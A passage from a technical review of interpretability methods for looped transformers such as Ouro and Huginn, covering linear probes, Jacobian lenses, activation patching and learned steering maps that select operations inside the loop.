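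Some networks gave the right answers without showing a staircase. One run with 16 iterations answered 99% of eight-link questions correctly, although the nodes for steps 2 to 7 never became decodable. The network may have stored these nodes in a form that a linear probe can't read, kept them at other tokens, or found the answer another way. The probe results alone can't distinguish these explanations.

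### How the training budget sets the pace

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of training iterations affects progress per iteration. In the main task, each input symbol stands for one way of rearranging four objects, and at every position the network must output the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Since every intermediate result is also an output, the researchers could follow progress with the output head, without probes.

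The networks solved the sequence from left to right, advancing a nearly constant number of positions per iteration. Training with different numbers of iterations for a sequence of n symbols changed the pace.

| Training iterations | Positions per iteration needed | Positions per iteration measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 networks, the measured speed was proportional to the required speed to the power 0.98, almost a direct proportion. Retraining a network with a different number of iterations also changed its speed. On a harder version of the task with 60 possible rearrangements, all four networks that had learned to advance one position per iteration sped up to about two when the researchers gave them fewer iterations.

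The rule has limits. Networks that tracked whether a list contained an odd number of ones never went slower than about one position per iteration, however many iterations they had. On the 60-rearrangement task, networks that needed a speed of four positions per iteration reached only about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with at most 25 million parameters and left Huginn and Ouro to future work.

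They also replaced the state at one position and iteration and let the loop continue. The error never spread to earlier positions. It spread to later positions that the network had not yet solved, but not to solved ones, and the boundary between solved and unsolved positions moved at the measured speed. The replaced position itself recovered in only one of the four kinds of network they tested, and in the others its error was nearly always permanent.

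Probes should cover the early iterations, before the network's state settles. Once it has settled, every further iteration looks the same and skipping one changes nothing, whatever the network did earlier. Across 64 small networks, Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between how similar successive iterations were and how well a network handled longer inputs.

The same network can work at different speeds on different inputs. Wu and colleagues trained a network only on eight-step walks with eight iterations. Its prediction advanced mostly one node per iteration on some walks and mostly two on others. Averaging across such walks would make these distinct steps look like gradual progress, so researchers should also examine individual inputs.

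### Why Huginn showed so little

Lu and colleagues found little sign of a chain of steps when they read Huginn's states with lenses. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the readout and the training may explain why their own networks differ. They note that their task gave the network the correct node at every step and practice at every distance, which ordinary pretraining does not.

The readout explanation has some support. In their own networks, the output head followed the walk in only one run for each number of iterations, while probes decoded every step in most runs. A lens could easily miss steps in Huginn too. But Huginn's states are at least partly readable. Wang and Reid found that the logit lens's top token matched the model's next token at 15% to 25% of positions throughout the loop, far more often than in the middle of Ouro's loop. They suggest that training Huginn at random depths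 prepared its output head for states from every iteration.

Those random depths are also part of the training explanation, since Sesodia and colleagues trained each network with a fixed number of iterations. But random depth alone does not prevent steps from forming. Liang and colleagues trained a carry network at random depths, and the logit lens still gave its intermediate entities peak probabilities of about 0.95 to 1.00 within the training range. Huginn's training also backpropagated through only the last eight iterations, and this comparison does not test the effect of that limit.

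In that carry network, each intermediate result appeared at a different token, and the result moved along the sequence as the loop ran. Lu and colleagues read only the prompt's last token, where even a perfect probe would miss such a chain of intermediate results.

The task may be the largest difference. Huginn got most of the arithmetic questions wrong, so it may often not have completed a successful chain of steps. Training a probe to predict the first result of each calculation, at every token, would show whether the readout missed that result or Huginn never computed it. This would need far more than the 67 questions in the original analysis, because a probe trained on Huginn's 5,280-number state could fit 67 examples perfectly by chance.

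### Moving a probe between iterations

A probe trained at one iteration can be tested at another without retraining, which shows whether the network stores the information in the same way. Kirin did this with Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with further reinforcement learning. The probes ranked candidate answers to the same question by comparing pairs of states:

score = w · (h_A − h_B)

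If the score is positive, the probe prefers answer A.

At layer 8, the probe's first choice was among the best answers 40% of the time in the first iteration, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, compared with 28% by chance. When tested on the fourth iteration, a probe trained on the first did 11 to 21 percentage points worse than one trained on the fourth. This suggests that the model stores the information differently in the first iteration than in the fourth.

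The reverse test suggests otherwise, because a probe trained on the fourth iteration worked about as well on the first iteration as a probe trained on the first. The difference was two points or less at layers 16 and 24, with a loss of about five points at layer 8. Kirin concludes that the first iteration mostly uses the same direction but holds the information weakly, so a probe trained there estimates the direction badly. Testing transfer only from earlier to later iterations would have been misleading.

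Even when iterations share a direction, some kinds of probe may not transfer between them. In the toy network, a fixed threshold on u failed at a later iteration, but ranking the two runs by u would have been right at every iteration. Kirin's probes also rank, so a classifier with a fixed threshold might still need retraining for each iteration.

### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Probes can also test for signs of a result that the model has not reached yet. Kirin's correctness probe used only the first 48 tokens of a written solution, before any answer appeared. Its AUROC was 0.758, far higher than that of the model's token confidence.

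Much of that advantage disappeared once the comparison accounted for question difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the depth of proof it needed, reached 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the hidden states alone. Combining everything gave 0.734, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true improvement could be zero.

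To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the information was also in the visible text. Both seemed to detect answers that the model was about to give too soon. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier than the correct one, and when it didn't, the probe was right only 52% of the time. On GSM8K, the same comparison gave 53%, which is consistent with chance.

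The hidden states contain information about whether the answer will be correct, but these controls leave it unclear whether that information reflects hidden reasoning. A probe intended to reveal unwritten computation should be compared with a baseline that uses the written text.

### Whether more loops close the gap with what the model says

A model's states may contain information that its written judgments don't reflect. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, tested whether more iterations narrow this gap. They ran four versions of Ouro for one to eight iterations and asked them to judge whether answers were safe or whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They also trained linear probes to make the same judgments from states 80% of the way through the layers.

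The gap between the probes and the model's written judgments generally narrowed with more iterations, both because the written judgments improved and because the probes slowly got worse. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that the model is getting better at expressing what its states contain. The experiment used existing answers, and the mathematics solutions came from a different model, so it didn't directly test whether Ouro can assess its own work.

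The decline seems to conflict with the rise that Kirin measured between the first and third iterations. But the two experiments involved different judgments and readings from different layers. Chen and colleagues also ran Ouro for up to eight iterations, twice as many as in its training, and its predictions get worse beyond the trained number anyway.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a vector for one of 50 concepts to the state, then asked the model whether it detected an unusual thought and what the thought was about. Detection improved as the total number of iterations increased, but the model identified the concept more accurately only when they added the vector in the final iteration. A vector added earlier passed through more iterations, but this did not make it easier for the model to report.

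### Readable results that the network can't use

A probe can show that information can be read from a state, but not that the network uses it. Kirin tried to improve Ouro's answers by pushing its states along probe-derived directions, but none of seven ways of choosing the direction consistently helped. This shows that pushing states along a direction that predicts success doesn't necessarily improve the answers. The tests were small and covered only some strengths of push, so they don't prove that the network ignores those directions.

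Sometimes the state contains a result that the next step needs, but in a form that step can't fully use. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped transformer that answered two-step questions, which require finding one entity and then looking up a fact about it. After the first iteration, the output head gave the correct entity a probability of nearly 1, even when the two facts had not been combined in training. The network had also learned the second fact, but it still failed on some of these new combinations. Replacing the state with the entity's embedding helped, which suggests that the second iteration could not fully use the state's representation of the entity.

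Liang and colleagues isolated such a difference in their carry network, where old results stayed readable but were nearly useless for the next step. They estimated a single direction from the average difference between fresh and old states. Adding it to the old state raised the next step's score from 0.038 to 0.698, slightly above that of a fresh state, while subtracting it from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031. Whether the network could use the entity therefore depended on a part of the state that a probe trained only to name the entity need not measure.

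## Reading hidden concepts with Jacobian lenses

A linear probe finds only the quantities it has been trained to predict from labels, so the researcher has to guess in advance what to look for. The Jacobian lens uses no labels and turns an intermediate state into a ranked list of words, which can include concepts that nobody thought to test for. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for transformers that run each layer once. Wang and Reid then adapted it to looped networks.

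### From derivatives to words

To fit the lens, a researcher chooses a source layer and a later target layer, then runs the model on many ordinary texts. For each text, backpropagation gives the derivative of the target state with respect to the source state, at the same token and at the tokens after it. The lens is the average of these derivatives, a single matrix J for each source layer:

J = average of ∂h(target) / ∂h(source)

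To read a state h from the source layer, the researcher multiplies it by J, which carries it forward to the target, and applies the output head:

z = W Norm(Jh)

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens where J is the identity matrix. The logit lens assumes that each concept keeps the same direction from the layer being read to the final layer.

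Suppose a state has two numbers, and the output head uses the first as the score for "Italy" and the second as the score for "boot". But at the source layer, the network stores Italy in the second number, and the later layers turn (a, b) into (2b, a). For the state h = (0, 3), the logit lens gives Italy a score of 0 and boot 3. The Jacobian J of the later layers has rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), so Jh = (6, 0), and the Jacobian lens correctly gives Italy 6 and boot 0.

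Including later tokens helps because models often retrieve facts before using them. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives the example of "Michael Jordan". A model already retrieves basketball at "Jordan", although the word "basketball" may come much later or not at all. According to Nanda, versions of the lens restricted to a single token only slightly outperformed the logit lens in the original tests.

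Fitting a lens takes one backward pass per text for each number in the target state. Ouro-2.6B's state has 2,048 numbers, so fitting on 1,000 texts takes about two million passes, though software can batch them. Far fewer texts may be enough, since Nanda reports that ten did almost as well as 1,000 in the original study. Once the lens is fitted, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication.

### Why a lens trained to predict the output differs

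The tuned lens also applies one matrix per layer, plus a constant, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* trains both to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues found that such a lens tends to return the answer too early and miss the intermediate concepts. Given "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", it could learn to map states that represent Italy to "lira", and so return "lira" at a layer where the model has only identified the country.

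A small calculation shows how a derivative avoids much of this. Suppose i is the strength of Italy in the state, and later layers compute a lira score of max(0, i − 1). In nine texts out of ten i is 0, and in the tenth it is 2. A straight line fitted to these cases has a slope of 0.5 and predicts a lira score of 1 when i is 2. The derivative is 0 in nine texts and 1 in the tenth, which averages 0.1, so the lens gives a lira score of only 0.2 when i is 2. The average derivative therefore leaves out most of the later step from Italy to lira, which the fitted line includes.

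The two approaches are sometimes similar. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if the states follow a normal distribution, the average derivative equals the slope of the best least-squares fit. This result doesn't apply to the example above because i takes only two values. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer states are far from normal, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The tuned lens also minimises a different error from least squares, so the result doesn't make the two lenses equivalent.

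### What the average keeps

Averaging derivatives over many texts removes any effect that varies from text to text. If raising a number in the state raises the target by 2 in half the texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is zero, even though the number matters in every text. Ostrow and colleagues show that J transmits a direction with a strength equal to the product of three factors: the average size of the direction's effect, its consistency across later tokens, and its consistency across contexts. In the four open models they tested, the lens's leading directions scored higher than random directions on all three.

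None of the factors depends on how much of the state's variation a direction accounts for, so the lens can return clear words while leaving most of the state undescribed. Wang and Reid approximated states as sums of up to 50 of the lens's word directions. These sums accounted for 21.5% of the variance in Ouro-2.6B, 10.2% in Huginn and 4.3% in Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary transformer used for comparison.

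The average becomes less informative as more layers separate the source from the target. Yan and colleagues found that the error grew with this distance in Qwen3-8B, and that a few pairs of tokens accounted for most of the derivative's size. Keeping only the 20% of pairs that contributed most raised their measure of how often the lens found intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1. Looping makes the problem of distance worse because it multiplies the number of layers a lens may have to cross.

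### Aiming a lens at each iteration

Wang and Reid unrolled the loop, so the derivatives through its repeated weights were exact. They fitted their lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens, leaving out the first 16 tokens of each.

Every lens first targeted the model's final state, as it would in an ordinary transformer. With this target, the lenses produced only punctuation for Ouro's first three iterations, and in Huginn they worked only for about the last two iterations.

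The size of J indicates how much of a state reaches the target, on a scale where a map that leaves the state unchanged scores 1. In Ouro, derivatives for individual texts scored 1.3 to 1.5 near the target. More than one iteration away, the average across texts fell to between 0.13 and 0.3 because the effects differed between texts and cancelled out.

Wang and Reid addressed this with a family of lenses that had nearer targets. For Ouro, they used four lenses, one for the end of each iteration, where deep supervision had trained the output head to work. For Huginn, they first used four lenses, aimed at iterations 4, 8 and 12 and at the output of the coda after iteration 16. They later added twelve more so that no state was more than one iteration from its target.

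### What the lenses found in Ouro

With these nearer targets, meaningful words appeared in Ouro's middle layers, at different iterations for different prompts.

| Prompt | Reading |
|---|---|
| Capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands | Paris is the top word at the end of iteration 1 and stays there |
| Currency of the country shaped like a boot | "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in iteration 1; Italy from iteration 2 |
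| 47 + 38 | "eighty" at the end of iteration 2; the full answer settles in the middle layers only in iteration 4 |

The riddle is the most informative case because "Italy" does not occur in the prompt, so the lens cannot simply be repeating a word from it. Italy is also an intermediate result that the model needs in order to find the currency, not the final answer. The lenses applied to Huginn's arithmetic had mostly failed to show such intermediate results.

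The addition example is weaker evidence. When Nanda and two collaborators tried to reproduce the original study on Qwen3.6-27B, the tests on translation and misspelt words succeeded, but those on arithmetic and poetry failed. The failures may be due to mistakes in the reproduction or to the model's weaker abilities. The lens also finds only concepts that have their own token, and a number like 85 may not have one.

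Wang and Reid conclude that harder tasks take more iterations to settle. Three prompts can't establish this, though the conclusion agrees with results from small networks trained on controlled tasks. Wang and Reid also cite Ouro's halting gate, which assigned exit probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 to iterations 1 to 4 on Wikipedia text. These probabilities are weaker evidence of when an answer settles than they seem, because trained gates often fire well after the answer has formed.

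A better check is to apply the logit lens, which does not use J, at the end of each iteration. On Wikipedia text, its top token after iteration 3 matched the final top token for 92% of tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's distribution and the final one fell from 1.7 nats after iteration 1 to 0.5 after iteration 2 and 0.1 after iteration 3. Most predictions had therefore settled by iteration 3, regardless of what the Jacobian lens shows about the concepts behind them.

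The Jacobian lens improves most on the logit lens in the middle of an iteration. In one test, the researchers asked Ouro to think of a sport and describe a match without naming it. Partway through iteration 3, as the model wrote about the atmosphere at a big match, the Jacobian lens gave "football" 0.50, "soccer" 0.21 and "rugby" 0.07, while the logit lens gave its top word only 0.03. Ouro later settled on rugby, even though "football" had ranked highest at that point.

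### Why Italy does not carry over between iterations

Ouro's middle layers contain the concept of Italy in iterations 2, 3 and 4. The simplest explanation would be that the state carries the concept from one iteration to the next. To test this, Wang and Reid used a fitted lens to map the state from the middle of iteration 2 to the middle of iteration 3, then checked whether they could still read Italy from the result.

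| State carried | Layers crossed | Similarity to the real target state | Italy still readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of an iteration to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of iteration 2 to middle of iteration 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

Distance alone doesn't explain the failure. Qwen's lens crossed 39 layers and produced a state with a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to the real one, but it preserved the concept of Italy. Ouro's lens produced a closer overall match, but the component for Italy was only about a tenth of its value in the real target state. A good overall match therefore doesn't guarantee that the lens preserves a particular concept.

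Wang and Reid trace the loss to deep supervision. At the end of each iteration, Ouro has to convert its representations into a form the output head can decode, and the next iteration converts them back into the form its middle layers use. The decodable form is specific to the end of an iteration. One layer before the end of the last iteration, the logit lens matched the final prediction for only 71% of tokens. An average derivative can't capture the conversion back if that conversion depends on the text.

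They say the concept is destroyed at the boundary and derived again in the next iteration. The lens result alone doesn't establish this, because a nonlinear step could also preserve Italy in a form that no average derivative can follow. Their interventions are stronger evidence that Ouro derives the concept again, because later iterations often restored the original answer after a change to iteration 2. The test in the table also followed only one concept in one prompt.

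Wang and Reid also tested whether a long lens can be built by multiplying short ones. For a single text, the derivative across two stretches of layers is the product of the derivatives across each. But a lens averages derivatives over texts, and the product of averages can differ from the average of products. If the two derivatives are 1 and 1 on one text and 3 and 3 on another, their products average 5, but the product of their averages is 4. When Wang and Reid split the computation at the ends of Ouro's iterations, the product of the short lenses had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00 with the long one. In Huginn, the similarity was 0.25 to 0.84. Researchers can therefore save memory by fitting a lens to each of Ouro's iterations separately and multiplying the results. The product still loses Italy because it closely matches the long lens, which also loses it.

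### A concept that stays readable in Huginn

Each of Huginn's lenses worked only in the one or two iterations before its target, so the researchers had to combine several to follow a concept through the loop. For "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Tokyo ranked first at these points in a single run:

| Lens aimed at | Iterations where Tokyo ranked first |
|---|---|
| Iteration 4 | 2–3 |
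| Iteration 8 | 7 |
| Iteration 12 | 10–11 |
| Output after iteration 16 | 14–15 |

The four lenses together show Tokyo present from iteration 2 or 3 to the end, whereas a single lens would show it only shortly before the target. Huginn's loop must keep regenerating Tokyo from the prompt, because old content faded within about two iterations in tests that cut or replaced the repeated input.

Tokyo is the answer and the intermediate result would be Japan, so this persistence is not evidence of a hidden chain of steps. In a longer version of the boot riddle, which asked about the currency before 2002, Huginn wrongly answered "the Euro". Words for Italy or its currency appeared only five times in its lens readouts across 67 virtual layers. Ouro answered correctly, and appearances of "Italy" in its readouts rose from 177 to 390 over the iterations, while "euro" fell from 259 in iteration 2 to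 188. This contrast is consistent with Huginn failing because it never worked out the country, though a concept missing from the lens readout may still be in the state.

The Jacobian lens's extra matrix matters most for states that the model was not trained to pass directly to the output head. In the middle of Qwen, the logit lens gave the model's next token an average probability of 0.003, while the Jacobian lens gave it 0.019. The logit lens alone gave 0.61 to 0.65 at the ends of Ouro's iterations and 0.47 after Huginn's coda.

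### Reusing a lens from another iteration

Since a loop repeats its weights, a lens fitted at one iteration might work at another. Wang and Reid compared the matrices of Huginn's lenses for iterations 8 and 12, matching source layers that were the same distance from their targets. The cosine similarity was 0.9991, but it fell to 0.43 when they misaligned the lenses by one iteration. In Ouro, matched lenses had an average similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs.

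The match depends on measuring distance from the lens's own target. When every Ouro lens targeted the final state instead, lenses for the same stored layer in different iterations were no more alike than other pairs (0.676 against an average of 0.711). A layer's contribution to the final output depends on how much computation remains, even if its weights are the same in each iteration.

Reusing one lens across iterations could save a lot of computation. Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers per token, so each target takes about 5.3 million backward passes over 1,000 texts. Separate lenses for the ends of the first 15 iterations would take about 79 million. If one lens works for all 15, the total falls to about 5.3 million, not counting the separate lens that passes through the coda.

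However, shared weights do not guarantee identical lenses, because a derivative also depends on the state. In the toy network, the same rule gave a derivative of v with respect to u of 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. Most of Huginn's states have nearly settled by iteration 8, which would also make the lenses similar. Ouro's lenses also matched best late in the loop, with a similarity of 0.988 between iterations 3 and 4. Fitting at least one early lens would help check whether a late lens can be reused on the first iterations.

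### False trends and missing words

Uneven distances between states and targets can create a trend that isn't in the model. With only four lenses, later states in Huginn were closer to their targets, so the number of concepts found rose with depth and the loop appeared to accumulate them. With a target at every iteration, the count rose over the first few iterations and then stayed roughly level until the coda. Using more targets also raised the total number of word appearances on one prompt from 638 to 1,622, and the 32 virtual layers that had seemed empty no longer did. Comparisons across depth should therefore use states at equal distances from their targets.

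The words also depend on how the researcher selects them. One method takes the lens's eight highest-scoring tokens. Another, called gradient pursuit, approximates the state by adding one word direction at a time, each chosen to account for what the earlier ones missed. This avoids filling the list with near-duplicates such as "Football" and "football". Of the tokens that either method selected for the same state, only 7% to 24% on average were selected by both.

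Most of Wang and Reid's conclusions held with both methods, but one exception shows how looking only at the top eight tokens can mislead. With that method, concepts that Qwen never wrote seemed to fade in its last layers relative to the words it did write. They did not fade with gradient pursuit, because the apparent fading came from competition for the eight places.

The choice of method also changed an estimate of how many words the models could hold in mind. Each model received lists of words to remember, and the estimate was the number of those words the lens could find. Ranking words by score found 2.4 in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in Qwen, while gradient pursuit found 4.9, 3.6 and 2.0. Qwen is the largest model but had the lowest count with both methods, so the counts probably measure how readable the states are rather than how many words the models can hold.

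### Content that has no effect on the target

The lens consists of derivatives, so it gives zero weight to any direction that does not affect the target. Wang and Reid named a category and asked each model to think of a member. In all three models, the lens ranked the intended concept no higher than comparable words. They argue that the lens cannot distinguish between an absent concept and one that the model holds but isn't using to choose the next token.

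This blind spot is narrower than their description suggests. J is an average over other texts, so a concept stored in its usual direction should be readable even when it has no effect in the current prompt. For example, Wang and Reid found that a topic was among the lens's top five words 77% of the time when they instructed Ouro to focus on it, compared with 39% in the control condition and 26% when they instructed Ouro to suppress it. The lens misses content stored in directions that seldom affect the target in ordinary text. That could include partial results kept in a special form for a later iteration, which researchers studying loops would want to find.

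Heavier training on unwritten reasoning could make the problem worse. Nanda warns that such models' internal representations may drift away from directions that correspond to words. Lenses also share the main limit of probes, which is that they cannot show by themselves what causes an output. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) classes them as observational tools.

### One trained model of each design

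Wang and Reid attribute the loss of the concept "Italy" at Ouro's boundaries to deep supervision rather than looping, because concepts stay readable in Huginn, which loops without deep supervision. But Huginn also re-reads its prompt, and Wang and Reid's own tests show that its concepts disappear without that input. Huginn's results therefore don't show that a carry loop without deep supervision would preserve concepts. The two models also differ in size, number of repeated layers and training.

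The main patterns also appeared in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, but this is not an independent test because that model is the same Ouro with further training. Separating the causes would require small looped models that differ only in deep supervision or only in whether they re-read the prompt.

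## Locating the circuit by changing states inside the loop

Lenses and probes show what information a state contains, but the network may never use much of it. To find out what produces an answer, a researcher has to change something inside the loop and check whether the answer changes. In any transformer, the researcher has to choose which component to change, at which token, and what to replace it with. In a looped transformer, the researcher also has to choose an iteration and decide whether to repeat the change in every later iteration.

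### Choosing what to change

Activation patching copies a value from one run, the donor, into another. Write h[t, l, p] for the state after layer l of iteration t at token p, and h′ for the same state in the donor run. The patch is

h[t, l, p] ← h′[t, l, p]

The same operation works on a smaller piece, such as one head's output or the part of the state that lies along one direction.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of activation patching. Suppose a clean prompt asks for the capital of France and a corrupted one asks for the capital of Japan. "Noising" puts a head's output from the Japan run into the France run. If the model stops answering Paris, the head's normal output was necessary. "Denoising" puts the head's output from the France run into the Japan run. If the model then answers Paris, that output was sufficient, given everything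 else in the Japan run.

Patching a value at one iteration tests what later iterations do with the change, including whether they undo it. Repeating the patch in all remaining iterations stops them from undoing it, but then the result can't show which iteration mattered. Choosing how many tokens to patch involves a similar trade-off. After a patch at one token, attention may restore the original information from copies at other tokens. Patching every token prevents this, but then the result can't show where the information was.

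The donor value usually comes from the same iteration of a different run. It can also come from a different iteration of the same run, which keeps the prompt constant and changes only the stage of the computation. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) tried this on two-step questions that Ouro answered wrongly after iteration 1 and correctly after iteration 3. It took a query from iteration 3 (the vector that determines which tokens a head attends to), put it into iteration 1, and read the answer at the end of iteration 1. A corrected answer would mean that the first iteration already had the information it needed but was attending to the wrong place. The two controls used a query from another question, one taken from iteration 3 and the other from iteration 1.

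Donor states from another iteration can differ in more than content. In the re-read network that Liang and colleagues trained to follow chains of relations, the state of a relation's token changes once the network has used that relation. The researchers patched this later state into the iteration when the network was due to use the relation. For the fourteenth relation in a 20-token prompt, accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between unused and used relations to the later state restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without any patch. Adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%. The relation itself never changed, so a researcher who saw only the failed step could wrongly conclude that the token had lost the relation.

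### Why editing a shared weight cannot locate a component

Deleting a head's weights removes it from every iteration at once. Besides hiding when the head matters, this can hide that it matters at all. Imagine that each iteration had its own copy of a weight W. The effect of a small change to the shared weight on the loss L is then the sum of the effects of changing each copy:

dL/dW = dL/dW(1) + dL/dW(2) + … + dL/dW(T)

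If the terms for a model's four iterations are 3, −1, −2 and 0, they sum to zero even though three of the iterations depend on the weight. A sum of 3 could come from one iteration or from all four.

Changing activations avoids the problem. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) disables heads one application at a time, meaning one head in one iteration, by replacing the head's output with an average. It compares the damage with that from disabling random sets of heads. The paper also warns that a percentage of applications is not a percentage of parameters. Ouro-2.6B stores 768 heads and applies each one four times, for 3,072 applications. Disabling a quarter of these could mean removing 192 heads from every iteration or all 768 heads from a single iteration.

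### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from derivatives:

change in output ≈ (donor value − original value) × derivative of the output

This estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it is accurate only if the output responds almost linearly to the change. In the toy network, the estimated fall in v at iteration 4 was too large because v stops responding to u once the value of u after iteration 2 drops below 1.2.

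A refinement averages the derivative over several points instead of using one. The toy patch lowers u from 1.5 to 0.75. The derivative is 0.5 for the first 40% of that change and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.2. Multiplying by the change of −0.75 gives −0.15, which equals the true change in v. The commonly used version, EAP-IG, is still an approximation because it averages between the two inputs rather than between two values of one state, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes.

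Researchers can also patch a single connection between two components, changing only what one head passes to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this path patching and describes ACDC, an automated method that uses it to find a circuit. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection in turn and dropping those whose effect is below a threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), ACDC took about five hours for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, an ordinary transformer from 2019, while attribution patching took under ten seconds.

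As of December 2026, no automated circuit search on a looped language model appears to have been published. The methods and their recent tests all concern ordinary transformers. One reason may be the number of connections to search. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports around ten thousand in GPT-2 Small. If each of Ouro-2.6B's heads and MLPs can feed every later one, a single pass through its 48 layers has about 330,000 connections. Four iterations have about 5.3 million, because four times as many components make sixteen times as many pairs. ACDC needs two runs per connection, so only an approximate search would be practical.

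*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) points out that the linear estimates used in approximate searches can miss interactions between components. Loops could make this problem worse. Suppose the same head fetches a fact at iteration 2 and again at iteration 3, and the answer needs only one of the two. Removing either alone has no effect, so a search that tests one application at a time would drop both. In a loop, this redundancy can arise simply because the same head runs again, whereas in an ordinary transformer a second component has to learn to be the backup.

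### Selecting a move without changing the weights

Without an automated search, Wu and colleagues worked by hand to find what makes one frozen block perform different operations at different iterations. Their prompts list the links of a ten-node graph in which every node leads to exactly one node, then name a starting node and a number of steps. The main network repeats a two-layer block six times and was scored only on its final answer during training.

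The researchers ran this network for six iterations on eight-step questions, so that it reached an answer, u. They then ran one extra iteration with a trained linear map, J, in front of it:

h(7) = F(J(h(6)))

The map transforms each token's 256 numbers separately and cannot move information between tokens, so the frozen block has to look up links in the prompt. One version of J was meant to produce the node after u, and reached that target 99.6% of the time. Another was meant to produce the node two steps after u, and reached it 98.2% of the time. With no map, the extra iteration gave the next node only 48.2% of the time. The test graphs were new to both the network and the maps.

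The map has 25,088 trained numbers, so it might be doing more than selecting an operation the block already has. Two results make this less likely. When Wu and colleagues applied maps twice in a row and read the answer after the second map, before the block ran, the answer was right only 0.66% of the time. How much the maps could do also depended on how the block had been trained. The researchers trained five pairs of networks from identical starting weights, scoring one of each pair only on its final answer and the other also on every intermediate step.

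| Training of the frozen network | One-step map | Two-step map |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every step | 100% | 13.2% |

Networks that had learned to move one node per iteration were easy to steer by one node and hard to steer by two. If the maps themselves supplied the operation, the two rows should be similar. It is still possible that some networks can take two steps but keep the switch in a form that a linear map can't reach.

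The control weakens with repeated use. Applying the one-step map twice reached the right node 93.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% without the second map. A one-step map followed by a two-step map was right 65.3% of the time, and the reverse order 74.5%. By the third use, accuracy was 56.3% for repeated one-step maps and 23.6% for repeated two-step maps. By the eighth, a mixture of the two was right 10.1% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten nodes.

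Results also differed greatly between training runs. In three other networks with the same design, applying the one-step map twice worked only 18% to 23% of the time, while applying the two-step map twice worked 85% to 98% of the time. Without intervention, those three networks mostly advanced two nodes per iteration. This fits the view that J selects from what the block has learned, so the 93.6% describes one network rather than the design.

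### Separating where a head looks from what it reads

To find out how the changed state alters the block's behaviour, Wu and colleagues split the output of an attention head into its attention pattern, α, and the value vectors, V, of the tokens it reads:

z = αV

Here α gives the head's attention weight on each position, and V contains the value vectors at those positions. Patching only the pattern combines α from one run with V from the other, while patching the head's output carries over the combined effect of α and V from the same run.

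The two patches should produce different answers. Suppose the walk in the first run has reached C, which leads to D. In the second run, the walk has reached A, which leads to B, and C leads to E. If the second run receives the first run's pattern, its head should look up C in the second run's graph and find E. If it receives the head's whole output, the answer should be D. In the small networks, patching one selected head's pattern produced E in 77.8% of cases, and patching its output produced D in 80.9%.

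The researchers then patched attention patterns between runs steered with the one-step map and unsteered runs on the same input. Using the steered run's patterns raised the unsteered run's accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, and the reverse patch lowered the steered run's accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%. Attention patterns therefore carry part of the map's effect, and the rest must come from other changes to the state.

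The last test swapped the attention patterns of the second layer's heads between a run with the one-step map and a run with the two-step map. Both runs had the same input, weights and state before the map. Putting the two-step patterns into the one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse swap raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The choice of move therefore affects the answer largely through these patterns. The figures are averages over three networks that the researchers selected because they showed both kinds of move, so the swaps may have less effect in other networks.

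### The same test in a fine-tuned Ouro

Wu and colleagues repeated the work on Ouro-2.6B with sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob." The prompt listed ten of these in shuffled order, and the question was who had the letter after a given number of passes. They first fine-tuned the model on one to four passes, for 200 updates of eight examples each. Then they froze the model and trained a map on one to eight passes, applying it before iterations 2, 3 and 4. All the tests used eight passes, a length included in the map's training but not in the model's fine-tuning.

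They used separate examples to choose sixteen heads in three late layers of iteration 4, then copied those heads' attention patterns from the steered run into the unsteered one.

| Run | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| No map | 0 |
| Map | 251 |
| No map, with the steered run's patterns in 16 heads | 248 |
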